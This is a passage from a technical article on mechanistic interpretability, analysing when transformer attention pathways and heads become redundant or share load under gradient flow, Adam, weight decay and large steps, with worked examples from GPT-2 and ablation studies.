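Adam removes much of the advantage that the stronger pathway gets from its larger gradients. In an idealised version of the worked example, every factor grows at the same speed, whatever its gradient. The two-factor pathways then end at 0.47 and 0.53, and the four-factor pathways at 0.43 and 0.57, compared with 0.06 and 0.94 under gradient flow. Adam does not behave exactly like this, particularly when gradients are noisy or change sign. But the calculation is a reason to doubt that a transformer's longer pathways would show the winner-takes-all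 result as strongly as linear networks do.

### Pathways that help on different inputs

Two pathways compete only to the extent that they reduce the error on the same inputs. In the neural race reduction, the effect of one pathway on another's learning depends on an average over the inputs on which both are active. If they are never active together, neither affects the other's learning. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends this analysis to ReLU networks, where a pathway's learning depends on how its input correlates with the desired output, with itself, and with the input to other pathways that lead to the same place.

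Saxe and colleagues give a small example in which four pathways solve the exclusive-or task, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Each pathway is active on one of the four possible input combinations, so all four grow. The learning curve they calculated for this arrangement closely matched those of ordinary ReLU networks trained on the task from small initial weights.

Pathways that direct attention to the previous token often help on only some of the same inputs. A positional pathway can help in any text, but matching common word pairs helps only when such a pair occurs. Suppose the attention score must match a fixed target on every input. The positional pathway has to supply the whole score when there is no familiar pair, so any contribution from word matching would push the score past the target when there is one. Word matching might grow early in training, but gradient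 descent would eventually reduce it to zero.

Once softmax gives a token an attention weight close to one, raising its score further barely affects the loss. A word-matching pathway that grew early can therefore survive after the positional pathway becomes strong enough to work alone. This would fit L0H7 in GPT-2, where common word pairs and position both raise attention to the previous token, but we cannot tell from the trained weights which of the two pathways grew first.

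## What does training select when there is no weight penalty?

If the strengths of two pathways must add up to 1, infinitely many pairs work, including 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and even 3 and −2. The loss is zero for every pair, so the data cannot determine which one training selects. Likewise, an attention head's scores stay the same if every weight that produces its queries doubles and every weight that produces its keys halves. The solution that training selects therefore depends on where the weights start, how the architecture multiplies them together and how large the training steps are.

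*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this freedom degeneracy and measures it with the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, so a lower $\lambda$ means more freedom. For two weights that must sum to 1, the low-loss region is a strip along a line with width proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. An ordinary isolated minimum with two weights has $\lambda = 1$.

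Bayesian learning from $n$ examples roughly favours the region with the lowest value of $n\ell + \lambda \log n$, where $\ell$ is the average loss. Degeneracy, which lowers $\lambda$, can therefore decide between solutions of equal loss. Here, though, $\lambda$ is 1/2 at every point on the line, even if each pathway is a product of several factors, so any preference for one pathway or two has to come from something else. Hoogland and colleagues also caution that the general connection between Bayesian learning and neural network training is not yet understood.

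### A duplicated input

The simplest case is a linear regression that receives the same input $x$ twice and predicts $w_1 x + w_2 x$. With the loss $L = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - (w_1 + w_2)x)^2\big]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, the two gradients are identical:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[x\,(y - (w_1 + w_2)x)\big]$$

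Every step changes both weights by the same amount, so $w_2 - w_1$ never changes, whatever the step size. If both start at zero, they stay equal. The best fit requires their sum to be $s = \mathbb{E}[xy]/\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, so training that converges must end with $s/2$ for each. This is also the solution with the smallest sum of squares, because

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)^2$$

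The first term on the right is $s^2/2$ for every solution, and the second is zero only for the equal split, so the equal split has the smallest norm. Gradient descent found this solution even though the loss doesn't penalize the weights.

The argument extends to any number of inputs. The gradient is always a linear combination of the input vectors, so weights that start at zero remain such a combination. Any other solution differs from the one training reaches by a vector perpendicular to all the inputs, so its weight vector is longer.

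The weights that training reaches depend on both the starting weights and the scale of the inputs. With $s = 1$, starting weights of 0.3 and 0 become 0.65 and 0.35, the solution nearest the start. If both weights instead start at zero and the second copy of the input is three times as large, the second copy supplies 90% of the prediction, because its weight grows three times as fast and each unit of weight adds three times as much.

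### The cost of a pathway with several factors

Suppose a pathway's strength is a product of $N$ factors, $w = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_N$, with $w$ positive. The average of the squared factors is at least their geometric mean, so

$$a_1^2 + \dots + a_N^2 \;\ge\; N\,(a_1^2 \cdots a_N^2)^{1/N} = N\,w^{2/N}$$

The two sides are equal when all the factors have the same size, so the least sum of squares that gives strength $w$ is $N w^{2/N}$. Two pathways of strength $1/2$ each need a sum of squares of at least $2N(1/2)^{2/N}$, which is $2^{1-2/N}$ times the minimum for one pathway of strength 1. That ratio is one half for $N = 1$, one for $N = 2$, and approaches two as $N$ grows.

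The last column of this table gives the cost of the solutions that gradient flow reaches from starting strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, calculated with the growth law for pathways with equal factors.

| Factors per pathway | One pathway supplies everything | Equal split | Gradient flow without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.78 | 3.49 |
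| 4 | 4.00 | 5.66 | 4.88 |

With three or four factors, gradient flow favours the stronger pathway but doesn't reach the least-norm solution. When the error reaches zero, all the factors stop changing, including those of the weaker pathway, and nothing else shrinks them. Smaller starting weights bring the result closer to the minimum. With three factors, making the starting weights a hundred times smaller lowers the penalty the final weights would incur from 3.49 to 3.09.

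The common claim that gradient descent leads to small weights is true only under some conditions. It holds exactly for the duplicated input when both weights start at zero. For two pathways with three or more equal factors, it holds only in the limit of very small, unequal starting weights.

### What weight decay would change

Weight decay keeps the competition going after the loss has become low. Suppose training adds $\mu/2$ times the sum of squared factors to the loss. If each pathway's factors are equal, its strength changes at the relative rate

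$$\frac{1}{w}\frac{dw}{dt} = N\left(r\,w^{1-2/N} - \mu\right)$$

where $r$ is the remaining error. Decay makes $r$ settle slightly above zero, because some error has to remain to balance the shrinking of the weights. With one factor, $w^{1-2/N}$ is $1/w$, so the weaker pathway grows faster in relative terms until the two are equal. With two factors it is 1, and the ratio between the pathways never changes. With three or more it rises with $w$, so the ratio widens until the weaker pathway has disappeared. The weaker pathway can shrink at a relative rate of at most $N\mu$, however, so a training run with little decay may end before it is gone.

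Decay also limits the total. The earlier example had ten visible tokens, and the loss was the negative logarithm of the attention weight on the previous token. Without decay, the scores in that example grow indefinitely, which can turn a shared load into redundancy. With decay, they settle at these values:

| Factors per pathway | Decay $\mu$ | Final strengths | Attention weight, stronger alone | Attention weight, weaker alone |
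|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 4.9 and 4.9 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.5 and 2.3 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 7.6 and 3.8 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 7.5 and 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

With one factor, weight decay keeps the pathways equal but can stop them growing before either is strong enough to work alone. The strength of the decay can therefore affect whether a model has redundant pathways, even where decay doesn't favour one pathway over the other.

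These calculations assume plain gradient descent. Under the idealised version of Adam from the previous section, all factors grow at the same speed. If decay also shrinks each factor in proportion to its size, the factors of both pathways approach the same value, however many factors there are. That would make the pathways more equal, whereas plain gradient descent makes them less equal when there are three or more factors.

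### Softmax attention with separate query and key matrices

The least sum of squares for a two-factor pathway, $2w$, has a counterpart for matrices. A matrix that links queries to keys can be broken down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm. The least sum of squares for two matrices with a given product is twice the product's nuclear norm.

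Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, prove that training can minimise the nuclear norm without a weight penalty. Their model has one attention head, one query vector per text and a fixed output layer that gives a yes-or-no answer. In every text, one token is best for the answer and all the others are worse by the same amount. Gradient flow trains the query matrix $Q$ and the key matrix $K$ on an exponential loss. The loss keeps falling as the best token's attention weight approaches one, so the product $KQ^\top$ grows without limit. But its direction approaches that of the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that give the best token a score at least 1 higher than every other token in its text.

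The result depends on keeping the two matrices separate. Tarzanagh and colleagues had shown that if training adjusts the product as one matrix, it instead minimises the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Both versions can compute the same scores, but they treat parallel pathways differently. If two directions raise the score equally per unit of strength, every split between them has the same nuclear norm, but the equal split has the smallest Frobenius norm. If one direction raises the score 1.2 times as much per unit of strength as the other, the nuclear norm is smallest when that direction supplies the entire score, while the Frobenius norm is smallest when it supplies 59%.

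For a head with a positional and a content-based term, the theorem would suggest that the less efficient term eventually becomes negligible. But the theorem describes the limit of infinite training, and the approach can be very slow. Even as a term's share of the total score shrinks toward zero, the term can still be strong enough to produce much of the attention pattern. Suppose two terms, with efficiencies of 1 and 1.2, both start at strength 0.01 and follow the two-factor growth law. When their total contribution to the score reaches 15, the less efficient one still contributes 3.1. With ten visible tokens, that term alone could give the previous token 72% of the attention weight.

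The assumptions are also restrictive. Sheen and colleagues first prove the result for diagonal matrices, whose directions don't interact, and assume that the limiting direction exists and that the initial loss is low enough. For general matrices, they need the data to have a special structure that ordinary text lacks. The best tokens of different texts must be perpendicular to one another, and so must the query vectors. Each query vector must be parallel to the best token in its own text. The remaining tokens must form pairs whose differences from the best token's direction cancel. The initial weights must also be aligned with this structure.

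The paper notes that the result agrees with reports that trained transformers have roughly low-rank weights, meaning that a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect. This agreement only weakly supports implicit regularisation, because explicit weight decay on separate query and key matrices penalises the same norm, so either could produce a low-rank matrix in a model trained with weight decay.

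### Positional or semantic attention

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, studied a head that learns to attend either by position or by content, which they call semantic attention. Their training loss includes an explicit penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert Q\rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength, so their result is not another case of implicit regularisation.

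In the main version of the model, a text consists of two tokens, each a random vector of $d$ numbers, and the two position vectors are opposites of each other. One trainable vector $Q$ produces both the queries and the keys. The head is trained to reproduce the output of a target that mixes two attention patterns. One pattern depends on the tokens' contents. The other, which has weight $\omega$ in the mixture, is a fixed table that depends only on their positions.

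Cui and colleagues calculated the minimum of the penalised loss as $d$ and the number of training examples $n$ grow with $n/d$ fixed. They found two competing minima, one positional and one semantic. At the positional minimum, $Q$ overlaps with the position vector but not with the direction that the target uses to compare contents. At the semantic minimum, the reverse holds. For a wide range of $\omega$, the positional minimum has the lower loss when $n/d$ is below a threshold, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above it. The threshold rises with $\omega$ because the content-based part of a mostly positional target takes more examples to detect. The calculation assumes that an algorithm used in the derivation converges, which they expect can be proved but leave for later work.

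A sharp switch from one mechanism to the other in this model is weak evidence that attention uses only one at a time, because $Q$ is a single direction and the head has little room for two mechanisms. Cui and colleagues also tried a head with two directions and started one in each mechanism. Its training loss was about as low as that of the better of two heads that each started with both directions in the same mechanism. They don't report what each direction contributed, so the combined head could have used both mechanisms or mainly one. The target was also a mixture, so the mechanisms are partly complementary, not duplicates.

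Training also does not necessarily end at the lowest point of the loss. In their main comparison, Cui and colleagues started gradient descent at the position vector or at the target's content direction, and it converged to the positional or semantic minimum, respectively. From random starts with $d = 100$, Adam reached one or the other. With larger $d$, it reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and many runs reached neither.

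Cui and colleagues also trained a small transformer to count how often each token occurs in a sequence of 15. When they set the weights that carry position information to zero and froze them, it learned to attend to identical tokens. When they did the same to the weights that carry token information for attention, it learned a pattern that hardly depended on the tokens. Both solutions were close to 100% accurate. After they unfroze the weights and continued training, the weights changed only slightly and the attention behaved as before. Once one mechanism works, the remaining error may be too small to build the other. This complements the calculation for unpenalised pathways, in which low error leaves an existing weak pathway in place.

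### Large steps

The gradient-flow results so far assume infinitely small steps. Kim and Lee show that large steps can reverse the outcome in deep linear networks.

Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $\kappa$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\kappa$. If $\eta\kappa$ is greater than 2, the distance grows and gradient descent cannot settle there. For pathways with $N$ equal factors each, the largest curvature at a solution is

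$$\kappa = N\sum_h w_h^{\,2-2/N}$$

where $w_h$ is the strength of pathway $h$. For $N > 2$, Kim and Lee prove that the equal split has the lowest curvature of all such solutions. These are the values for two pathways with a total strength of 1:

| Factors per pathway | Curvature, one pathway | Curvature, equal split | Step sizes that rule out one pathway but allow the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
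| 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 3 | 2.38 | 0.67 to 0.84 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.7 | 0.10 to 0.19 |

With three or more factors, dividing the strength between the two pathways to minimise the norm therefore gives the least flat solution, and the flattest solution has the largest norm. "Implicit regularisation" can mean a preference for low norm or for flatness, which lead to opposite predictions about parallel pathways.

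Early in training, the strengths and the curvature are small, so even large steps behave much like gradient flow. One pathway grows stronger than the others. As it approaches the target, the curvature rises above $2/\eta$ and the pathway's strength starts to oscillate around the target. Suppose each factor of this pathway rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, which leaves 99% of its original value. The factors of a much weaker pathway might rise and fall by only 1%, which leaves 99.99%. Over many cycles the stronger pathway shrinks, and the weaker one grows to make up the total.

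This continues until the curvature falls to about $2/\eta$. With four factors and a step size of 0.6, the pathways end up split at about 0.84 and 0.16, so they are only partly balanced. With a step size of 0.71, the split becomes equal. Nothing restores the imbalance if the step size later falls, so a temporary phase of large steps could have a lasting effect.

Kim and Lee observed this rebalancing in linear networks and in a three-layer network with two pathways and a tanh nonlinearity, though the tanh network generally needed slightly larger steps. They also tested pathways of unequal length. With three layers in one pathway, seven in the other and a target of 1, their conditions for the flattest solution give the shorter pathway 81% of the strength and the longer one 19%. They say strength moves towards the longer pathway because the shorter one is sharper when it supplies everything.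 Their formula contradicts this for a target of 1, where the curvature is 3 for the shorter pathway alone and 7 for the longer one alone. Splitting the strength between them is flatter than using either alone, which is enough to explain the movement.

Their proof covers less than the experiments. It shows which solutions are stable, and that the imbalance shrinks near the equal split if the curvature stays close to the stability threshold. They take this curvature condition from other work on large-step training. They also do not prove that a network dominated by one pathway will ever get close enough to the equal split for the argument to apply.

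For positional attention, the most interesting possibility is that large steps could make long pathways redundant. Under gradient flow, the weaker of two four-factor pathways in the softmax example could never exceed a strength of 0.12. If large steps equalised the pathways early, later growth to a total score of 12 would give each a strength of 6, and either one alone would put 98% of the attention weight on the previous token. But the rebalancing would have to happen before softmax saturates. Once one four-factor pathway reaches a score of 12, the curvature in this example is only about 0.009, so the step size would have to exceed 200 to make the solution unstable.

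### Proofs, extrapolations and a test

The results on duplicated inputs, the cost of a product and the flattest split are mathematical facts about the models they cover. Sheen and colleagues' theorem holds under strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights. None of these results shows that pathways become redundant. They describe how pathways divide a total or which direction the weights approach, but redundancy also requires each pathway to be strong enough on its own.

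Any claim that implicit regularisation creates or removes redundant positional pathways in a language model is therefore an extrapolation. It assumes that the pathways behave like separate products, although in a real head they often share weights. It also assumes that the results still hold with Adam, random batches of data and a loss computed from the model's predictions rather than directly from attention.

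An experiment could separate the competing explanations by training small transformers in which one head has two position terms with the same number of factors but no weights in common. The experimenter would vary the step size and the weight decay independently, use the same starting weights in each condition, and compare the models at equal training loss. Deleting each term from the score, and then both, would show whether they are redundant. For plain gradient descent, the calculations predict:

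| Training | Two factors per term | Four factors per term |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps, no decay | Ratio stays as it started | Weaker term stays small but does not disappear |
| Small steps, with decay | Same ratio, lower total | Weaker term disappears |
| Large steps, no decay | Same ratio | Terms become more equal, if softmax has not yet saturated |

Repeating the runs with Adam would show how far these predictions apply to the way developers usually train language models. If the four-factor terms became equal at every step size, Adam's scaling of the gradients would explain this better than a preference for flat solutions would.

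## Do separate heads learn the same positional pattern?

Several heads in one model often learn the same positional pattern, but they are fully redundant only if the information they copy also has the same effect on later components.

For two heads in the same layer, this follows from the arithmetic. Let $x_j$ be the vector that the layer reads at position $j$, and let $W_h$ be the product of head $h$'s value and output matrices. If both heads have the same attention weights $a_{ij}$, their joint output at position $i$ is

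$$W_1 \sum_j a_{ij} x_j + W_2 \sum_j a_{ij} x_j = (W_1 + W_2) \sum_j a_{ij} x_j$$

Two heads with the same previous-token attention pattern behave exactly like one head with the matrix $W_1 + W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the matrices they apply to the previous token. If the matrices are equal, both heads make the same copy, and removing one halves the total. The remaining half may be enough for a later head that turns the copy into an attention score, because softmax saturates. If the matrices pick out different properties of the previous token, removing either head loses information. If they are opposites, the heads cancel, so removing one changes the output but removing both does not. The attention patterns alone cannot distinguish these three cases.

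A network can also gain capacity by using the same attention pattern in several heads. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and one head can write to at most 64 of them. Two heads that attend to the previous token can copy twice as much information from it as one head can.

### Six heads that act as one

The six first-layer heads of GPT-2 small whose attention decays over about 50 tokens are L0H0, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9 and L0H10. To compare heads by position alone, one can split each key into the average key at its position, $\bar k_j$, and a remainder that depends on the text. About 500 texts are enough to estimate the averages. Applying softmax to the positional part of the scores gives the head's positional kernel (leaving out the constant divisor):

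$$\kappa_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i^\top \bar k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i^\top \bar k_m}}$$

In the first layer, a head's kernel is roughly the attention pattern it would have if every token were the same. The kernels of the six heads fall off at similar rates. Those of L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7 concentrate on about the last five tokens, while those of L0H5 and L0H11 are nearly uniform.

Heads that share a kernel can have different attention patterns. L0H1 also has a slowly decaying kernel, but it attends almost entirely to earlier copies of the current token. Even the six heads weight tokens differently, with L0H6 giving more weight to keywords and L0H8 to common words such as "the".

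It is still possible to treat the six as a single unit. Let $f_h(x)$ be the factor by which head $h$ favours token $x$, and let $Z_h$ be the sum by which softmax divides. $Z_h$ stays fairly constant within one kind of text because it averages over many tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 independent tokens, this average varies only $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 14%, as much as the factor for a single token. With $Z_h$ held constant, the joint output of the six heads is approximately

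$$\sum_j \kappa_{ij}\, u(x_j), \qquad u(x) = \sum_h \frac{f_h(x)}{Z_h}\, W_h x$$

Each token contributes one vector $u(x)$, and the heads add up these vectors with weights that fade over about 50 tokens. Some neurons in the first feed-forward network use this sum to detect the kind of text, such as religious writing, or British as opposed to American English. This approximation predicts when these neurons become more or less active over a passage, but it is often wrong at individual positions. It also treats the current token as if it were always "the".

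The six heads can therefore act as one unit without being interchangeable. Together they can write to up to 384 dimensions, six times as many as one head. How much their matrices $W_h$ overlap is an open question, as it is for the previous-token heads from L2H2 to L4H11, whose attention patterns are better understood than what they copy.

### Heads that start as duplicates

Training can push every head towards the same pattern before any specialise. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the previous twelve, which form three groups of four. Each group affects that token through its own matrix, and the nearest group has the strongest effect. With three heads, the network can give each group its own head.

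At the start of training, all three heads attended evenly to every visible position. By step 60, all three were concentrating on the nearest group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group while the other two stayed, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. Yüksel and colleagues saw the same sequence of competition and specialisation with different optimisers, starting weights and orders of importance.

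They explain the early duplication with a simplified regression model, trained by gradient flow without a weight penalty. In this model, each group is a single position. If $h$ heads start out identical and already lean slightly towards the most important position, they all converge on that position. Each head's value matrix converges to

$$V = \frac{m_1}{h}\, V_1$$

where $m_1$ is the strength of that position's effect and $V_1$ is its direction. The attention patterns are then exact duplicates, but each head supplies only $1/h$ of the output. Removing one of three heads leaves two thirds of the required contribution. Measured by output, the heads share the load, much as pathways with equal starting strengths divide a common target.

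Small differences between the heads eventually separate them. Yüksel and colleagues prove that if the heads start within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the identical case, they stay within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of it for a time proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Reducing the initial difference from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ doubles this guaranteed time. When the heads in their minimal transformer started exactly alike, the model learned only the most important pattern and then stopped improving.

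Heads may not be interchangeable even while their patterns are similar. When one head starts to learn a new group, its value matrix changes before its attention moves. It therefore adds unwanted information from the old positions, and the remaining heads learn to add the opposite. Removing that head at this stage would leave the other heads' corrections with nothing to cancel. The regression model predicts this, and Yüksel and colleagues found the same opposing value matrices in their minimal transformer.

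The theory suggests that whether heads remain duplicates depends on how many useful patterns there are to learn. In the regression model, heads leave the dominant position one at a time, and the rest continue to share it. With five heads and only three useful patterns, three heads would presumably stay on the most important position. Too little training data can have a similar effect. With 600 training samples, the three-head network concentrated on two groups and gave the third little weight.

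If the previous token is the most informative one, this would predict that a language model has many previous-token heads early in training and fewer later, as heads find other useful patterns. That prediction extrapolates from one layer and artificial data. In a deep model, heads in different layers read different vectors, so they do not start out as near-identical competitors.

### One previous-token head or three?

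The number of previous-token heads that a two-layer transformer learns varies between controlled experiments. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) used sequences of 256 characters. Within each sequence, a few trigger characters are always followed by the same successor, but the successors change between sequences, so the model needs an induction head to find them. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the previous-token attention, while several second-layer heads shared the induction.

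Bietti and colleagues inferred this from attention patterns and did not test it by removing heads. They note that using several heads makes it harder to identify which one performs a function, and that the function may appear in different heads across training runs. They also trained with a small amount of weight decay ($10^{-4}$), so the result does not show what training would produce without weight decay.

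Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found three previous-token heads in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks. The model receives two images, each followed by its label, and then a third image from one of the same two classes, whose label it must output. An induction head can do this by matching the third image to the earlier image of the same class and copying that image's label.

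Singh and colleagues found that any one of the three first-layer previous-token heads was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were many-to-many. Singh and colleagues call the previous-token heads redundant, but above-chance accuracy is a weak criterion. For instance, a head that raised accuracy from 50% to 70% would meet it but fall far short of replacing the other two. The result shows that several heads supply usable information, which could also be true if each provided only part of what the induction heads need.

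The evidence is stronger for the eight heads in the second layer, where Singh and colleagues compared removing one head with keeping only that head:

| Second-layer heads left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| Head 3 only | About 98% |
| All except Head 3 | About 98% |

Head 3 alone can therefore perform nearly all of the task, and so can the other seven heads together. The first layer cannot be solving the task by itself, because accuracy with only one second-layer head left on depended on how strongly that head attended to the correct label. The heads are redundant when measured by accuracy, although the effects on the loss might look more like each head contributing part of the result. This redundancy is also in attention by content, since induction heads attend based on a match rather than a fixed distance.

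Removing any head other than Head 3 had almost no visible effect, even though some of those heads performed well alone. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against judging heads only by removing them. Their keep-one test, adapted from Michel and colleagues' 2019 work on head pruning, shows what a head can do by itself, even if other heads would make up for its removal.

Redundancy arose even though Singh and colleagues did not use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop spare components. They also trained eight versions of the network, each with a different second-layer head as the only one active in that layer from the start. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but somewhat later than the full network. The additional heads therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for the final performance.

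The same explanation may not hold for previous-token heads. When Singh and colleagues gave one first-layer head a perfect previous-token pattern throughout training, the loss followed a similar course to the ordinary network's, including the sudden drop. Giving several heads this pattern made little further difference. The drop became much sharper, lasting about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000, only when they also supplied the copied information and kept it separate from the rest of the residual stream. In these models, learning to attend to the previous token seems to have been less of an obstacle than learning to copy its information in a form the second layer could use.

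Differences between the two tasks may help explain why Bietti and colleagues' model had mainly one previous-token head and Singh and colleagues' model had three. Bietti and colleagues' model had to learn the pattern across 256 positions, and a simplified version of it learned the previous-token weights much faster for early positions than for late ones. In Singh and colleagues' five-token sequences, a useful head only had to read the previous token from the two label positions. Several heads could learn such a small pattern more easily. But the models also differ in their number of heads and their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

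### Several paths between the same positions

Attention paths can also connect the same positions in different layers. Muşat (2024) trained networks to follow chains of pairs in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*. For example, given "a b", "b c" and "c d", a query "a" should lead to "b", then "c", then "d". The tokens were random vectors whose components had a variance of 1, so always predicting zero would give a mean squared error of about 1.

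The largest model had 24 layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks. After training on four-step chains, its error was 0.031. Muşat identified its circuit from the attention patterns and found several paths that connected the same positions. To test the circuit, Muşat replaced the pattern of every useful head with one that attended only to the expected position, and gave the other heads patterns that attended evenly to all positions or only to the current one. With these replacements, the error rose only to 0.045.

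This test kept all the identified paths, so it shows that they are nearly sufficient together, but not that any of them is redundant. Muşat then removed each remaining path separately, in this model and in three smaller ones. For most paths, the error rose to between 0.17 and 0.89, so the other paths could not replace the missing one. A later-layer head can read the same position as an earlier head and obtain different information, because the layers in between have added to the residual stream there.

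The exceptions were the first useful heads in each model, which attend to the previous position. When Muşat replaced their patterns with uniform attention, the error stayed between 0.05 and 0.1. The test's setup explains this more simply than a second source of the same information would. In the intact model, the attention patterns of later heads depend on the information that the previous-token heads copy. Muşat had already fixed those patterns by hand, so disrupting the copying could not change them. The small rise in error measures only what the previous-token heads contribute in other ways.

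The three smaller models also show that a circuit can be larger than necessary without containing duplicates. Each model used four heads for a task that three could solve, and their circuits differed greatly apart from the first head. Removing a path other than the first head's from any of these circuits caused substantial damage.

### Features spread over several heads

A language model may divide a function among several attention heads, though interpretability researchers often assign it to one. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in an 18-layer transformer. They describe their results as preliminary, comparable to experiments discussed at a lab meeting.

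One study trained a separate model to reproduce the effect of a layer using 100,000 features, only a few of which should be active at once. Each feature moves one kind of information, and its attention pattern is a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's heads. In a second version, each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, the one-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

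Jermyn and colleagues take this as evidence of attention superposition, in which the model spreads features over several heads. The result does not establish redundancy, because if a feature needs a combination of two patterns, neither head can replace the other. Two heads with exactly the same pattern could also put the one-head version at a disadvantage. If each head supplied half of the copied information, the one-head version might need two features where the unrestricted version needs only one. Removing the heads separately and together would distinguish these explanations.

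Their results also suggest that heads with the same pattern may often copy different things. Many features had nearly the same mixture of heads, and therefore nearly the same attention pattern, but moved different information. These groups of features varied smoothly in size, from narrow ones to broad ones that included induction. We would expect the opposite if heads with the same pattern usually had the same function.

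Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, but did not know what this arrangement was for. A single head cannot attend negatively, because softmax makes all its weights positive, but a sum of head patterns can if some of them have negative coefficients. The previous-token pattern then helps to compute a difference between neighbouring tokens. If two heads supply the two parts of such a difference, both are necessary, even if other heads also attend to the previous token.

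They also looked for representations that span layers by training one sparse dictionary, a set of features that combine to reconstruct a network's internal vectors, on the value vectors from layers 4 and 10 together. They then trained a separate dictionary on each layer. At the same error, the joint dictionary needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined, as one would expect if most features appeared in both layers. But both layers read the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, so their values can overlap even if their heads attend to different positions or write different outputs.

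## How can one tell that a second pathway exists?

If an attention pattern survives the removal of one pathway, that pathway may still have been doing half the work, because softmax can hide a large loss in the attention score. Suppose a head can see 50 positions, every score is zero except the previous token's, and two pathways add to that score. If the intact pathways add up to $s$, the previous token gets the weight $e^s/(e^s+49)$:

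| Each pathway adds | Both intact | One intact | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | above 0.9999 | 0.984 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.984 | 0.527 | 0.02 |

The two pathways that each add 8 to the attention score are redundant, and the two that each add 4 share the load. Removing one redundant pathway halves the score but lowers the attention weight by only 0.016. The losses from removing each one separately add up to about 0.03, but removing both lowers the weight by 0.98. For the load-sharing pair, the separate losses add up to 0.91 and the joint loss is 0.96, so single ablations give a reasonable estimate of the pair's combined effect.

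One can undo the saturation by converting the weight to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the previous token's weight to the total weight on all other tokens. In this example the log-odds equal $s - \ln 49$. Removing the two redundant pathways one after the other lowers them from 12.1 to 4.1 to −3.9, a drop of exactly 8 each time. Log-odds are therefore good for detecting that a pathway contributes, while the weight is better for judging whether the head could still work without it.

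The result also depends on the length of the text. With 1,000 visible positions, a single pathway that adds 8 gives the previous token only 75% of the weight. A pair of pathways that is redundant early in a text is therefore noticeably less redundant later.

With more than two pathways, even removing them in pairs can fail to reveal the redundancy. If three pathways each add 8, removing any two still leaves a weight of 0.984. Testing every combination of GPT-2's six early previous-token heads would take 64 runs. Removing each head alone, keeping each alone, removing all six and removing none would take 14 runs and catch most cases of interest.

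### Repair after an ablation

The arithmetic so far assumes that the rest of the network stays the same when a pathway disappears, but often it changes. Rushing and Nanda trace the discovery of self-repair to work by Kevin Wang and colleagues on indirect objects, in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Ablating these heads made other heads, known as backup heads, do more of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* then found similar compensation when whole layers were removed, on a dataset of factual statements.

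When Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, they identified two mechanisms behind the repair, and neither requires a spare pathway.

One is the final normalisation. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. A head that helps to predict the next token usually writes in roughly the same direction as other components do, so removing its output shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that is left. If the head directly contributes $d$ to a logit $z$, the logit after the ablation is

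$$\frac{S}{S'}\,(z - d)$$

With $z = 15$, $d = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the new logit is 14.79. It falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's effect, even though no other component changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda studied a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. When they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens. It shrank on 99% when they used the head's average output instead, and on all of them when they used zero. Across many layers and models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough, and elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, a different quantity.

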